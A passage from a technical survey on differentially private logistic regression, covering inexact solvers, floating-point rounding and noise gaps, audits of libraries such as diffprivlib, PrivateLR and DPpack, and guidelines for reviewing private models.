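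Gurobi solved every problem, often in less time than the baseline took to train, but some runs took a long time and problems with more than 30 features were difficult. The privacy of these models depends on the solver. PRSMA's proof requires pure differential privacy, and OPDisc has δ > 0, so PRSMA as it stands would not make that privacy robust, although the paper says it would.

A certificate also covers only the problem given to the solver. The integer program in the 2019 version replaces the square root in π(w) with a variable λ and the constraint λ² + ‖w‖² ≤ R². At the optimum, λ is sure to equal the square root only if the last coordinate of η is positive. That coordinate is negative in half of all draws, and Gurobi then certifies the optimum of a different objective. Using the coordinate's absolute value would fix the mismatch without harming the privacy argument, because the argument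 only shifts the coordinate upwards.

### Keeping the solver away from the data

A robust privacy guarantee is much easier to achieve if the solver has no access to the private records. Vietri, Tian and colleagues (2020) build artificial datasets this way in *New Oracle-Efficient Algorithms for Private Synthetic Data Release*. In each round of their main method, the exponential mechanism picks a statistic that the artificial data reproduce badly. The solver then receives only the statistics picked so far and some fresh noise, so its work is post-processing. It can return a poor answer or run forever without weakening the privacy guarantee, though the artificial data may then be useless.

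*Differentially Private Linear Programming* (2025) applies the same principle to linear programs, adding noise to the costs and constraints before solving. This works when a modest number of noisy quantities can describe the whole problem, which is not the case for the training loss of a neural network.

### What this offers for neural networks

No practical solver can certify that a neural network's weights are a global minimum of its training loss. Stochastic gradient descent gives no sign when it misses the minimum, so PRSMA would have no certificates to count and would almost always report failure. OPDisc needs the exact minimiser, and OPSamp needs a proven limit on the solver's error. Neel and colleagues suggest using OPSamp on non-convex problems and measuring its accuracy empirically. That is a reasonable way to assess accuracy, but the size of the noise still depends on α, which nobody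 can verify for a network. DP-SGD is the usual choice because its privacy guarantee does not depend on where training ends.

Splitting the data can still help. PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which the 2018 paper discusses as related work, trains many models on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their votes on new records. One person's record can change only one model, and so only one vote, however badly that model was trained. PATE needs no certificates because it releases the outcome of a noisy count, while PRSMA releases an answer from a single part. However, PATE answers a fixed number of queries instead of publishing a model. A trainer with unlabelled public records can label them with PATE's answers and train a publishable network on the result, using any solver and stopping rule.

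## Rounding error and finite-precision arithmetic

A computer stores each parameter with a fixed number of significant binary digits, 53 in double precision and 24 in single precision. The exact minimiser of a logistic regression almost never has an exact representation in that many digits, so even a solver that runs until the parameters stop changing returns an approximation. The unit roundoff u, the largest relative error from one rounding, is 1.1×10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 6.0×10⁻⁸ in single precision.

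In the running example (n = 10,000, λ = 0.01, ten parameters), the minimiser has length at most 12, because its penalty cannot exceed 0.69, the objective's value at zero. Rounding it to the nearest representable vector moves it by at most 12u, where u is the unit roundoff. The gradient at the rounded point can be as large as 3.5×10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 1.9×10⁻⁷ in single precision. A model stored in single precision can therefore meet a gradient tolerance of 10⁻⁶, but it may not meet the 10⁻⁸ used in the worked example for AMP.

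Rounding does more damage in the gradient that the stopping test uses, in the objective values that many solvers compare, and in the noise.

### The computed gradient

The gradient is an average over n records, and the program rounds after every addition. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard bound on the error in a running total of n numbers, which is about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error from a single rounding. If each record's gradient has length at most 1, the average gradient is therefore off by at most about nu.

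Each record's gradient also has an error of its own, mostly from the inner product x·w. For the logistic loss this adds up to d‖w‖u/4, and an allowance of 10u covers the remaining operations. The computed gradient then differs from the true one by at most

r ≈ u(n + d‖w‖/4 + 10).

Better summation methods reduce the first term. Pairwise summation adds the numbers in a binary tree, which replaces n by log₂ n. Kahan summation carries the lost digits along in a correction term, which replaces n by about 2. With ‖w‖ = 12, the running example gives:

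| Summation method | r in double precision | r in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | 1.1×10⁻¹² | 6.0×10⁻⁴ |
| Pairwise | 6.0×10⁻¹⁵ | 3.2×10⁻⁶ |
| Kahan | 4.7×10⁻¹⁵ | 2.5×10⁻⁶ |

If the computed gradient has length at most γ, the true gradient has length at most γ + r. The trainer therefore replaces γ by γ + r in the distance bound γ/λ, and the sensitivity for output perturbation becomes

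2(L/n + γ + r)/λ.

Like γ, r must be computed from public numbers, so the table uses the bound of 12 rather than the length of the fitted model. The correction is negligible in double precision, but in single precision with a running total it raises the sensitivity from 0.0202 to 0.14. The simplest solution is to convert the final model to double precision and compute the last gradient at that precision, whatever precision the solver used.

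Gradient descent with a fixed number of steps has no stopping test, but rounding still affects every step. The earlier proof that two neighbouring runs stay close still works if the effect of the replaced record is increased from 2L/n to 2L/n + 2r, where r bounds the rounding error per step in each run. In single precision with a running total, this makes the sensitivity bound seven times as large.

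Strict tolerances can fall below r even in double precision. The tolerance that Iyengar and colleagues used for AMP, 1/n², is smaller than the rounding-error bound for a running total once n exceeds about 208,000. Beyond that point, a pass by the computed gradient doesn't guarantee that the true gradient would also pass.

These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors are usually much smaller. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the error grows in proportion to √n · u. *Probabilistic Error Analysis For Sequential Summation of Real Floating Point Numbers* (2021) derives bounds that are typically a hundred times tighter than the worst-case ones. These analyses treat rounding errors as random, but a privacy guarantee has to hold for every dataset, including those where the errors all have the same sign. In single-precision tests in *Probabilistic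 Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019), the actual error exceeded a probabilistic bound for vectors with more than a million entries.

Casacuberta and colleagues give an example with 25 million records, each equal to 1 or 2. In single precision, adding the ones first gives the correct sum, 33.6 million. If the twos come first, the total stops at 16.8 million, because adding 1 to that number rounds back to the same number.

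### Summation order on graphics processors

The order of additions matters in practice because graphics processors change it for speed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that matrix libraries use different routines depending on the processor and the shape of the matrices. Tensor cores, the processors' matrix units, also cut off digits instead of rounding to nearest. How they do this is officially undocumented and differs between hardware generations. Results can vary between runs on the same machine if a program uses atomic operations, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) measures this variation and tests deterministic replacements.

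Both papers are about reproducibility, which privacy doesn't require. The bound of nu holds for any order of additions, as long as each addition rounds to the nearest representable number. Output perturbation whose sensitivity includes r therefore stays private even if two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The bound doesn't cover the truncation inside tensor cores, so the final gradient check should use ordinary double-precision arithmetic.

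### Solvers that compare objective values

Many solvers accept a step only if it lowers the objective. Close to the minimum, the objective is almost flat. At a distance t from the minimiser, in a direction with curvature h, it lies only ht²/2 above its minimum, and the program cannot see a difference smaller than about uJ. The steps therefore become indistinguishable at a distance of about

t = √(2uJ/h).

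With J = 0.5 and h = 1, this is 10⁻⁸ in double precision, although the values themselves are accurate to about 10⁻¹⁶. *Riemannian multigrid line search for low-rank problems* (2020) describes the same limit, the square root of the machine precision, and its effect on line searches. The Wolfe conditions, the usual rules for accepting a step, require a sufficient decrease in the objective, and rounding error can make this requirement impossible to meet.

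The gradient at the stalling point has length ht = √(2huJ). For a curvature of 0.26, this length is about 5×10⁻⁹ in double precision and 1.2×10⁻⁴ in single precision. In single precision, the solver can therefore stall long before reaching a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. In double precision, it can just reach the AMP example's tolerance of 10⁻⁸, but not the 10⁻⁹ needed to make AMP's second noise smaller than the first in every direction. Rounding in the sum over records can raise these limits by up to a factor of √n.

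Gradients do not have this problem, because near the minimum they are proportional to t rather than t². Hager and Zhang's line search, which the 2020 paper adopts, therefore compares slopes instead of objective values. Someone using an ordinary solver can finish with fixed-size gradient descent steps, which do not compare objective values and can continue until the gradient is about as small as r.

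Recent work on physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy differential equations, shows that a stalled solver can appear to have converged. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) traces many failures of these networks to running L-BFGS in single precision. The solver stopped when progress fell below 10⁻⁷, which is less than the relative spacing of single-precision numbers, 1.19×10⁻⁷. *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (2026) proves that such a test cannot detect progress smaller than about 2u times the loss, where u is the unit roundoff, however small the tolerance. Neither paper involves private training, but anyone who relied on the same test there would underestimate the solver's error.

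A reported gradient of zero does not always mean that the solver has found a minimum. *The Danger of Double Precision* (2026) describes how scikit-learn's Gaussian process regression returns a zero gradient when a matrix factorisation fails numerically. L-BFGS-B then stops as if it had reached a minimum. Calculating the gradient separately at the final point guards against such failures, as long as the program also rejects non-finite results.

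### Gaps in the noise

The privacy proofs for Laplace and Gaussian noise assume that the noise can take any real value, so every output is possible under both neighbouring datasets. Floating-point noise can take only some values. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that this limitation can destroy the privacy guarantee.

The textbook way to draw Laplace noise takes the logarithm of a uniform random number, usually a multiple of 2⁻⁵³ or of a coarser step. The resulting noise values skip many representable numbers in an irregular pattern. When this noise is added, the possible outputs for a count of 100 only partly overlap those for a count of 101, and any output outside the overlap reveals which count was used.

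At a nominal ε of 10⁻⁶, a single answer ruled out one of these two counts almost 40% of the time. Such a procedure can't satisfy differential privacy with any finite ε unless δ is about 0.4. Adding more noise hardly helps, because widening the distribution doesn't remove the gaps. All four general-purpose privacy systems that Mironov examined had this flaw. On one of them, fewer than 1,000 queries with a total ε below 10⁻⁶ were enough to reconstruct a database of 18,000 records.

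Two obvious repairs to floating-point noise fail. Rounding only the noise to a grid does not help if the true values under the two datasets differ by half a grid step, because the possible outputs then lie on two grids that share no points. Letting the noise take every representable value also fails, because floating-point numbers are more finely spaced near 0 than near 1, so adding noise to 1 rounds away last digits that adding it to 0 would keep.

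Mironov pointed out both problems in 2012, but several libraries later adopted noise generators that still had the second. In *Precision-based attacks and interval refining*, Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues (2022) examined IBM's diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP. At ε = 1, about 25% of the outputs for a count of 0 could not have come from a count of 1. Gaussian noise is also vulnerable. In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) report success rates of up to 92.56% for a floating-point attack on DP-SGD.

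### Sums that are more sensitive than their formulas

Even perfect noise is too small if rounding raises the sum's sensitivity above the value used to set the noise scale. In an example from Mironov, changing one number by 1 changes a double-precision running total by 129. Casacuberta and colleagues found that essentially every library they studied used the sensitivity of the sum without rounding. At ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, they ran supposedly private sums on pairs of neighbouring datasets and could almost always tell which dataset had produced the output. In one experiment they were wrong in only 3 of 20,000 runs.

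A single rounding is enough to cause the worst case. If all the records lie in a narrow range far from zero, their sum can be so large that the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers is wider than the range. Replacing one record may then move the rounded sum from one of these numbers to the next. In the paper's construction, this makes the sensitivity n − 1 times its ideal value. Subtracting the lower end of the range from every record before summing prevents this. Kahan summation, which Mironov had suggested as a remedy, does not, because the error comes from rounding the final sum.

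For other sums, the corrected sensitivity is the ideal sensitivity plus the largest rounding error on each of the two datasets, as it is for an inexact solver. DP-SGD needs this correction because it adds noise to a sum of clipped gradients. With 512 gradients of length at most C, a single-precision running total can be off by 0.016C, which raises the sensitivity by about 3%. Pairwise summation reduces the increase to less than 0.1%.

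The bound is useless if the running total is stored in bfloat16, a common machine-learning format with eight significant binary digits. A running total of ones in this format stops growing at 256. The analysis must also count the error in full for both datasets, even though they share all but one record, because a matrix library whose routine depends on batch size could change the order of every addition when one record is added.

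### Rounding to a grid and discrete noise

Rounding protects the output if it comes after the noise and uses a grid that does not depend on the data. Mironov's snapping mechanism clamps the value to [−B, B], adds Laplace noise, rounds to a multiple of a power of two about as large as the noise scale, and clamps the result again. For a sensitivity of 1, the mechanism raises ε by a factor of only 1 + 2⁻⁴⁹B. The rounding adds an error of up to the noise scale. The privacy proof requires a correctly rounded logarithm and a special uniform generator.

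Susag and Hsu (2026), in *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*, checked floating-point implementations of private mechanisms by computing the exact probability of every output. They used half precision, which has 11 significant bits, to keep the number of cases manageable. For the inputs 0 and 1, their tool found outputs of the textbook Laplace mechanism that only one of the inputs could produce. It also verified that the snapping mechanism, with a nominal ε of 1 and a clamping bound of B = 10, satisfies differential privacy at ε = 1.06.

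Haney and colleagues avoid the coarse grid with interval refining. The program draws random bits to narrow down where the noisy value lies, and stops once every number in the remaining interval would round to the same floating-point number. The result has the same distribution as exact noise followed by rounding. Rounding is post-processing, so the original privacy guarantee still holds. The noise must be centred on the true value when it is drawn, because drawing it around zero and adding it afterwards would reintroduce the rounding problem. Their implementation produces 30,000 Laplace samples per second, fast enough for most linear models.

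Discrete noise avoids fractions. The program rounds the value to an integer multiple of a step h, adds integer noise to that integer, and multiplies by h only at the end. For output perturbation, rounding the model before adding the noise counts as additional solver error. It moves each neighbouring model by up to h√d/2, so the sensitivity grows by h√d. In the running example, h = 6×10⁻⁵ adds about 1% to the sensitivity.

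*Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (Kalinin and Pagh, 2026) gives half that increase, h√d/2, which is too small here. For instance, with h = 1, the numbers 0.49 and 0.51 round to 0 and 1, so the distance between them grows by 0.98, which is more than h/2. The figure h√d/2 is correct if the program rounds each record's contribution before adding them up and neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of a record.

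Their own mechanism rounds the output of the Gaussian mechanism, rather than its input, to a grid with spacing ξ, shifted by a public random amount. The program draws the grid point directly, using probabilities from the normal distribution function, and never computes the unrounded output. It uses high-precision arithmetic for draws too close to a boundary. Because the result is a rounded Gaussian output, all existing privacy accounting for Gaussian noise still applies, including the analysis of random batches in DP-SGD. The rounding adds ξ²/12 to the variance. In the running example, σ is about 0.16 for ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, so a spacing of 0.016 raises the variance by less than 0.1%.

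Kalinin and Pagh also tested the mechanism in DP-SGD, training an image classifier and fine-tuning the language model BERT at ε between 0.5 and 8. Accuracy was close to that achieved with ordinary Gaussian noise, and training took 3–7% longer with batches of 512. Discrete Gaussian noise increased training time by about 45% for the image classifier and 320% for BERT. The secure mode of Opacus, a widely used DP-SGD library, was slightly slower than the new mechanism. Kalinin and Pagh regard its floating-point protection as a heuristic without a formal guarantee.

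None of these methods hides how long the program takes. Jin and colleagues found that the time needed to draw discrete noise can reveal how large the noise is, and they report attacks on a private sum with success rates of up to 99.65%. This matters most for systems that answer queries from outsiders, because a trainer who publishes one model can usually keep the running time secret.

### What AMP's second noise covers

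Redberg and colleagues set AMP's second noise for a sensitivity of 2γ/λ. Replacing γ with γ + r, where r bounds the rounding error in the gradient, makes the noise cover that error too. In the worked example for AMP, r is about 2×10⁻¹² in double precision, and γ is 10⁻⁸.

The noise that AMP adds to its output can also cover rounding error in b, the noise vector it adds to the objective. Suppose the program's b is always within a distance a of an exact normal draw. The rounding then changes the gradient of the perturbed objective by at most a/n, which the trainer can also add to γ. The proof for AMP still works, with the exact draw in place of the program's b. When n is 10,000, an error of 10⁻⁹ in b changes the gradient by at most 10⁻¹³. If the generator is less accurate in rare cases, the trainer has to add the probability of those cases to δ.

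| Source of error | Does the second noise cover it? |
|---|---|
| Rounding in the gradient, in any order of summation | Yes, with γ + r in place of γ |
| A solver that stalls | Only if the final gradient still passes the test |
| Rounding in the first noise, b | Yes, if its size has a known limit |
| Rounding in the second noise and in the final addition | No |
| A predictable random number generator | No |
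| Running time and error messages | No |

The final addition therefore needs one of the safe methods above. With the doubled σ₂ of 0.029 from the worked example, the dithered mechanism could use a grid spacing of 0.003.

The fixed-step method of Watkins and Arora has no second noise to cover these errors, but adding a very small amount should be enough. Rounding moves the last iterate by at most r/λ, about 10⁻¹⁰ in the running example, and the data and the exact iterate still determine the noise vector, as AMP's argument requires. With the same share of the privacy budget as in the AMP example, this second noise would need a standard deviation of about 2×10⁻⁷.

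## Checking a software library or a trained model

Most people who train a private logistic regression call a library, so its developers have already chosen the solver, the tolerance and what happens when the solver fails. Anyone who can read the source code can check those choices in five steps:

1. Find the privacy theorem that the developers cite, with its ε, δ and definition of neighbouring datasets.
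2. Work out what the theorem assumes about the solver, such as an exact minimiser, a gradient below some tolerance or one particular update rule.
3. List every setting that can stop the solver, including the defaults of the numerical package underneath.
4. Follow the code after a failed run to see what it returns, what it reports and whether it charges the privacy budget.
5. Look for noise that the program adds after the solver returns, and check that it allows for the solver's error on both neighbouring datasets.

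If the privacy theorem assumes an exact minimiser and the code adds no noise after the solver runs, the stated ε is unproven, however strict the tolerance, unless the solver has its own privacy theorem, such as the one for a fixed number of gradient steps.

### The solver in IBM's diffprivlib

IBM's open-source Python library diffprivlib includes a private version of scikit-learn's logistic regression. In IBM's *diffprivlib.models.logistic_regression* (2019), the developers cite the 2011 paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues for a guarantee of pure ε-differential privacy. That theorem needs the exact minimiser of the perturbed objective. The program passes the objective to SciPy's L-BFGS-B solver and stores the result as the model's coefficients, with no further noise. The solver stops when

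- the largest component of the gradient is at most `tol`, which is 10⁻⁴ by default,
- an iteration lowers the objective by a relative amount of at most 1.4×10⁻¹⁴, or
- the run reaches `max_iter`, which is 100 by default.

When the solver reaches its iteration limit, the library warns that the solver failed to converge. It then returns the coefficients and deducts the full ε from the privacy budget, just as it does after a successful run. SciPy returns status 1 when a run reaches a limit and status 2 when it stops for another reason, such as a failed line search. The library tests only for status 1, so it gives no warning for status 2.

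The rule about small decreases in the objective counts as convergence, so it can also end a run without a warning. IBM's code fixes the threshold at 64 times the machine precision, according to the conversion in SciPy's *optimize.minimize lbfgsb*. This rule should rarely matter at the default tolerance. With a gradient of 10⁻⁴ and a curvature of 0.1, a good step lowers the objective by about 5×10⁻⁸, far above the threshold. But if a user sets `tol` to 10⁻⁹, the run can stop when the gradient is still about 5×10⁻⁸, fifty times the requested tolerance, because with the same curvature the decreases then fall below the threshold.

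SciPy also returns the gradient at the final point, with the comment that it "should be 0 ish", but diffprivlib discards it. Users cannot recalculate it because the library, rightly, does not reveal the noise vector. A reviewer who wants to know how close the solver gets to the exact minimum has to add a line to the source to record the length of this gradient, then run the modified program on artificial data.

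The warning and the iteration count (`n_iter_` on the fitted object) depend on the data and have no privacy protection. The library also raises an error if the training data contain only one class. If Alice has the only positive label, replacing her record with a negative one makes the library return an error instead of a model, so no δ below 1 can satisfy differential privacy for that pair of datasets.

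### What the default tolerance guarantees

Converting the tolerance into a distance requires knowing the scale of the objective. diffprivlib sets the penalty strength to 1/(Cn), where C is scikit-learn's inverse measure of regularisation, and divides the noise vector b by n. Both choices are consistent with an average loss, so λ = 1/(Cn). The loss function comes from an internal module of scikit-learn, and a reviewer should confirm that the installed version averages the losses. If it summed them, the noise would be too small by a factor of n.

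A limit of `tol` on every component allows a gradient of length √d · `tol`, so a run that passes the gradient test is within

√d · `tol` · C · n

of the exact minimiser. With the default tolerance, C = 1 and no intercept, this gives:

| Records | Features | Distance guaranteed by the gradient test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

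A distance of 10 equals the length of the parameter vector of a model whose 100 parameters are all 1. These figures are upper bounds on the error. The actual error may be thousands of times smaller, because the data usually add to the penalty's curvature and the last step often takes the gradient well below the tolerance. However, a privacy proof needs a bound that holds for every dataset, and the default settings don't guarantee a smaller one.

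On a large dataset, the solver may also stop with a leftover gradient longer than the noise term. With ε = 1, 100 parameters and features of length at most 1, b has an average length of about 361. Its contribution to the gradient, b/n, has an average length of about 0.036 for 10,000 records and 0.00036 for a million. The default tolerance allows a leftover gradient of 0.001 in both cases, which is almost three times the length of the noise term for a million records.

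Warm starts make this more dangerous. With `warm_start=True`, the solver begins at whatever coefficients are stored in the object, even if the user copied them from a model trained without noise. For a million records and ten features, b/n typically has length 0.000036, so each of its components is below the tolerance of 0.0001. If the copied model is the ordinary minimiser for the same data and penalty, the first gradient test passes and the library returns that noiseless model unchanged.

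### Extra regularisation, long features and the intercept

A second file, IBM's *diffprivlib.mechanisms.vector* (2019), draws the noise using the corrected 2011 procedure, which first deducts 2 ln(1 + c/(nλ)) from ε. With C = 1 and features of length at most 1, nλ is 1 and the deduction is 0.45. At ε = 1, the program uses the remaining 0.55 and adds no further penalty. At ε = 0.1, the deduction exceeds ε, so the program raises λ by 8.9/n and draws the noise with ε/2. In the example with 10,000 records and 100 features, the stronger penalty lowers the guaranteed distance from 10 to about 1.

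The deduction is wrong for feature vectors longer than 1. The library computes c as a quarter of `data_norm`, the largest allowed length of a feature vector, but the curvature of the logistic loss grows with the square of that length. The formula is therefore safe only up to a length of 1, and beyond that c can be too small. IBM's usage example has `data_norm=12` and ε = 2. With those values, two classes, C = 1 and no intercept, even the sharper determinant comparison of Watkins and Arora proves only ε = 3.2 for an exact minimiser. Users can avoid the problem by rescaling the feature vectors by a public constant so that their length is at most 1, and setting `data_norm=1`. If they omit `data_norm`, the library measures it from the data and warns of a privacy leak.

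By default the program also fits an intercept, which scikit-learn normally leaves out of the penalty. The objective then has no guaranteed curvature in the intercept direction, so neither the distance bound nor the strong convexity in the theorem holds unless the program adds its extra penalty, which includes the intercept. It is safer to set `fit_intercept=False` and add a constant column to the features, so that the constant counts towards the length limit and the penalty covers its coefficient.

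### TensorFlow Privacy and two R packages

TensorFlow's *tf_privacy.logistic_objective_perturbation* trains a logistic regression with the 2012 algorithm of Kifer, Smith and Thakurta, whose theorem also requires the exact minimiser. The user chooses the number of epochs (passes through the data) but cannot set a tolerance. The fixed-step theorem of Watkins and Arora could cover a run with full gradients, a constant step size and enough steps. However, the documentation doesn't specify the step size or batch size, and it doesn't mention noise after training.

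The function returns the test accuracy after every epoch. These accuracies depend on the intermediate models, which the 2012 theorem would not cover even if the solver reached the exact minimum.

PrivateLR, a package for the statistical language R, uses objective perturbation by default. Its manual, *Differentially Private Regularized Logistic Regression* (Vinterbo, 2018), defines the model as the exact minimiser and states that the model's coefficients are ε-differentially private. The source code in *linclass.r* (Vinterbo, 2013) calls R's general-purpose optimiser `optim` with the BFGS method and adds no noise to the result.

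According to the R Project, `optim` stops by default after 100 iterations, or when it cannot lower the objective by a relative amount of about 10⁻⁸. Neither rule limits how far the result is from the minimiser. For ε = 1 and 10,000 records, PrivateLR chooses a λ of about 0.0005. With that λ, a result whose objective is within 10⁻⁸ of the minimum could still be about 0.006 from the minimiser.

When `optim` reports a failure, PrivateLR adds "nonconvergence" to a status text and still returns the coefficients. Vinterbo warns that the guarantee covers only the coefficients. A user who publishes the whole fitted object also publishes its convergence code, its evaluation counts and a measure of accuracy on the training data. If all the labels are equal, the package returns fixed coefficients, which reveals a lone positive label as surely as diffprivlib's error message does.

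Giddens and Liu (2023) describe *DPpack*, a larger R package, as accessible to people without a strong background in differential privacy. *DPpack* uses the same `optim` method with the same defaults. It keeps only the coefficients and discards the convergence code, so a failed run looks like a successful one. Both R packages also offer output perturbation, but they scale the noise to the exact minimizer's sensitivity, 2/(nλ), and don't account for the solver's error.

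DPpack's logistic regression also computes its gradient incorrectly. The correct formula multiplies each record's features by the slope of the sigmoid curve for that record. The code multiplies a list of n slopes by a matrix with one row per feature and one column per record, and R applies the slopes down each column in turn. With two features, the first record gets the first and second slopes, the second record gets the third and fourth, and so on. The result is correct only if there is one feature or all the slopes are equal, as they are at the starting point of zero. Otherwise, the solver follows a wrong gradient and can stop where the true one is far from zero. A user can avoid this by supplying the penalty as a function, without its gradient, instead of choosing the built-in `'l2'` option, because `optim` then estimates the whole gradient numerically.

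The original researchers were more open about solver failures. Chaudhuri, Sarwate and Monteleoni (2013), in *Documentation for Regularized LR and Regularized SVM code*, explain that their program prints the solver's return code beside each model and that any value other than zero means a convergence error. In some of their experiments, objective perturbation had trouble converging at a λ of about 10⁻⁴, which is diffprivlib's default for 10,000 records. (The program also prints an ordinary, non-private model on the first line, so its output is not safe to publish as it stands.)

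For objective perturbation, the programs compare as follows:

| Software | What ends the run | What the user sees after a failure | Noise after the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| diffprivlib | Gradient test, tiny decrease or 100 iterations | A warning at the iteration limit, otherwise nothing | None |
| TensorFlow Privacy | A set number of epochs | No convergence test documented | None documented |
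| PrivateLR | Small decrease or 100 iterations | A word in the status text | None |
| DPpack | Small decrease or 100 iterations | Nothing | None |
| The 2013 research code | L-BFGS stopping rules | A nonzero return code | None |

### Statistical audits

An auditor can also treat the library as a closed box and look for leaks in the models it produces. Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, tested several methods this way, including diffprivlib's objective perturbation and their own implementation of output perturbation. For logistic regression, the audit has four steps:

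1. Change one record of a dataset D to make a neighbour D′, choosing the change that should move the model furthest. Lu and colleagues estimate the movement with the influence function, which approximates how the coefficients respond to extra weight on one record, and adjust the record by gradient ascent within the length limit.
2. Train 10,000 models on each dataset, then train a classifier to tell from the coefficients which dataset a model came from.
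3. Choose a set S of coefficients that are much more common under D than under D′ according to the classifier.
4. Train another 10,000 models on each dataset and count how many fall in S.

The new models in the last step prevent a set that fitted the first batch by chance from inflating the result. If n₁ of the N models from D and n₀ of the N from D′ fall in S, then with about 95% confidence ε is at least

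ln(n₁/n₀) − 1.96 √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀ − 2/N).

The formula ignores δ, which is zero for the logistic regression methods here. With N = 10,000, counts of 2,000 and 1,000 give a lower bound on ε of 0.62, which would refute a claimed ε of 0.5 but not one of 1. When ε is small, one record barely changes the counts, so Lu and colleagues insert up to eight copies of the altered record and divide the resulting bound by the number of copies.

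They ran the audit on six public datasets, cut to at most 1,000 records each, at nominal values of ε from 0.1 to 50. Each audit required 40,000 training runs and took 10 to 40 minutes. Their choice of altered record usually exposed much more privacy loss than earlier attacks did. They reported no violation for logistic regression.

The two violations that Lu and colleagues reported were in other methods. The naive Bayes classifier in diffprivlib revealed noisy class counts that it had forced to add up to the exact number of records, so anyone could tell two datasets of different sizes apart with certainty, at any ε. For the random forest, the developers had defined ε for adding or removing a record, while the audit replaced one. The measured privacy loss exceeded the stated ε until Lu and colleagues switched to the developers' definition.

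Neither fault involved a solver, and the audit was not designed to find faults that did. At some combinations of ε and λ, the optimisation in logistic regression failed so badly that the coefficients were useless, and the audit detected almost no privacy loss. Lu and colleagues wanted to test models that people might use, so they changed the regularisation to avoid those settings, which removed the runs in which the solver had performed worst. The evidence that early stopping can leak data still comes from constructed examples, such as the solver that rounds to different grids, not from an audit of a working library.

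An audit can refute a privacy claim but can't confirm it, because it tests only a few of the enormous number of possible dataset pairs, and only one set of outputs for each. The sample size also limits what an audit can detect. With 10,000 models per dataset, Lu and colleagues can't reliably measure probabilities much below 1%, and the largest ε they can detect is about 7.3. They would probably also miss the rounding solver, because its two grids differ only in the last digits. If a classifier treats the coefficients as ordinary measurements, the two clouds of points it has to separate are nearly identical.

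Lu and colleagues point out that accidentally adding too little noise tends to make a model more accurate, so a trainer who picks the most accurate library at a given ε is more likely to pick a faulty one.

### The 2020 guidelines

Kifer and colleagues wrote their guidelines after Facebook and the research partnership Social Science One set out to give academics privacy-protected access to data on shared web links. They want developers to start with a mathematical proof, then review the code against it, and only then test. They also warn that citing a published theorem is not always enough, because the paper may contain wrong constants, state some assumptions outside the theorem or use another definition of neighbouring datasets. AMP's missing factor of two is one such error.

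One recommended design has three layers. The first computes exact results from the raw data and bounds their sensitivity, the second adds noise and tracks the privacy budget, and the third processes the noisy results. The third layer has no access to the data, so a solver there can fail in any way without harming privacy. Linear regression fits this design well because the program can add noise to the covariance matrix, which summarises the whole dataset, and then solve for the coefficients from the noisy matrix. Logistic regression has no exact summary of this kind, so its solver normally has to work with the data, and the privacy review then has to cover the solver's accuracy.

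Kifer and colleagues' guidelines list continuous solvers, such as those used in objective perturbation, among the finite-precision problems that reviewers should look for. They suggest replacing objective perturbation with a form of output perturbation that does not need the optimum, or with a variant that adds a little noise to the result. When privacy depends on a heuristic solver, they recommend that the solver certify its own success, with extensive tests of whether it terminates correctly as a last resort.

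They also call for cryptographically secure random numbers, with no stored seeds and a separate seed for each parallel process. diffprivlib lets users fix a seed to make results repeatable, but anyone who learns the seed can regenerate the noise. With three or more classes, the library fits one model per class and passes the same generator object to each fit. If the user fixes the seed and sets `n_jobs` above 1, separate processes can start from identical copies of the generator and give every class the same noise vector. Comparing two of the models would then cancel the noise.

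To check the noise, the guidelines recommend drawing about 10 million samples and applying the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails of a distribution. A result above 3.878 is a failure, though a correct generator will still fail 1% of the time. The test works for objective perturbation because the length of the noise vector b should follow a known gamma distribution. It would not reveal the gaps in floating-point noise.

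Developers need to test the solver separately, using artificial data and keeping the noise vector. The first test compares the program's gradient with a numerical estimate at several points away from zero, which would have caught the fault in DPpack. The second computes the full gradient of the perturbed objective at the final coefficients and compares its length with the tolerance. The test data should include difficult cases, such as perfectly separable classes, a single positive label, duplicated features and unusually large noise vectors.

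### Judging a model that already exists

The coefficients alone do not show how accurate the solver was. A reviewer needs the version of the library and its settings, including n, λ, the length limit on the features, the tolerance, the iteration limit and the starting point. The reviewer also needs to know how many other models the trainer fitted to the same data. A convergence warning in the log is a reason to reject the stated guarantee, but a log without one is weak evidence that the solver converged, since three of the programs above can fail without a warning that a user would notice.

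For output perturbation with pure differential privacy, the reviewer can often calculate a corrected ε. If the trainer set the noise for an exact minimiser but the solver guaranteed a gradient of length at most γ on every dataset, the model satisfies

ε · (1 + nγ/L).

Suppose the stated ε is 0.5, with L = 1, 10,000 records and ten features. With a limit of 10⁻⁴ on each component, γ can be as large as 0.00032, and the provable ε is about 2.1. The formula does not apply if the solver could have reached an iteration limit before meeting that limit on some dataset, even if it did not on the real one.

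Objective perturbation has no such correction. Setting a stricter tolerance in diffprivlib or `optim` makes a large leak less plausible but does not supply the missing proof. Before publishing anything, a trainer has several ways to obtain one:

- Fit an ordinary model, check the full gradient, and add noise for the sensitivity 2L/(nλ) + 2γ/λ.
- Run a fixed number of gradient descent steps and add noise at the end.
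- Keep objective perturbation and modify the library to add AMP's second noise, preferably with the tighter accounting of Redberg and colleagues.
- Use DP-SGD, which TensorFlow Privacy users can do by switching to TensorFlow's *tf_privacy.logistic_dpsgd*.

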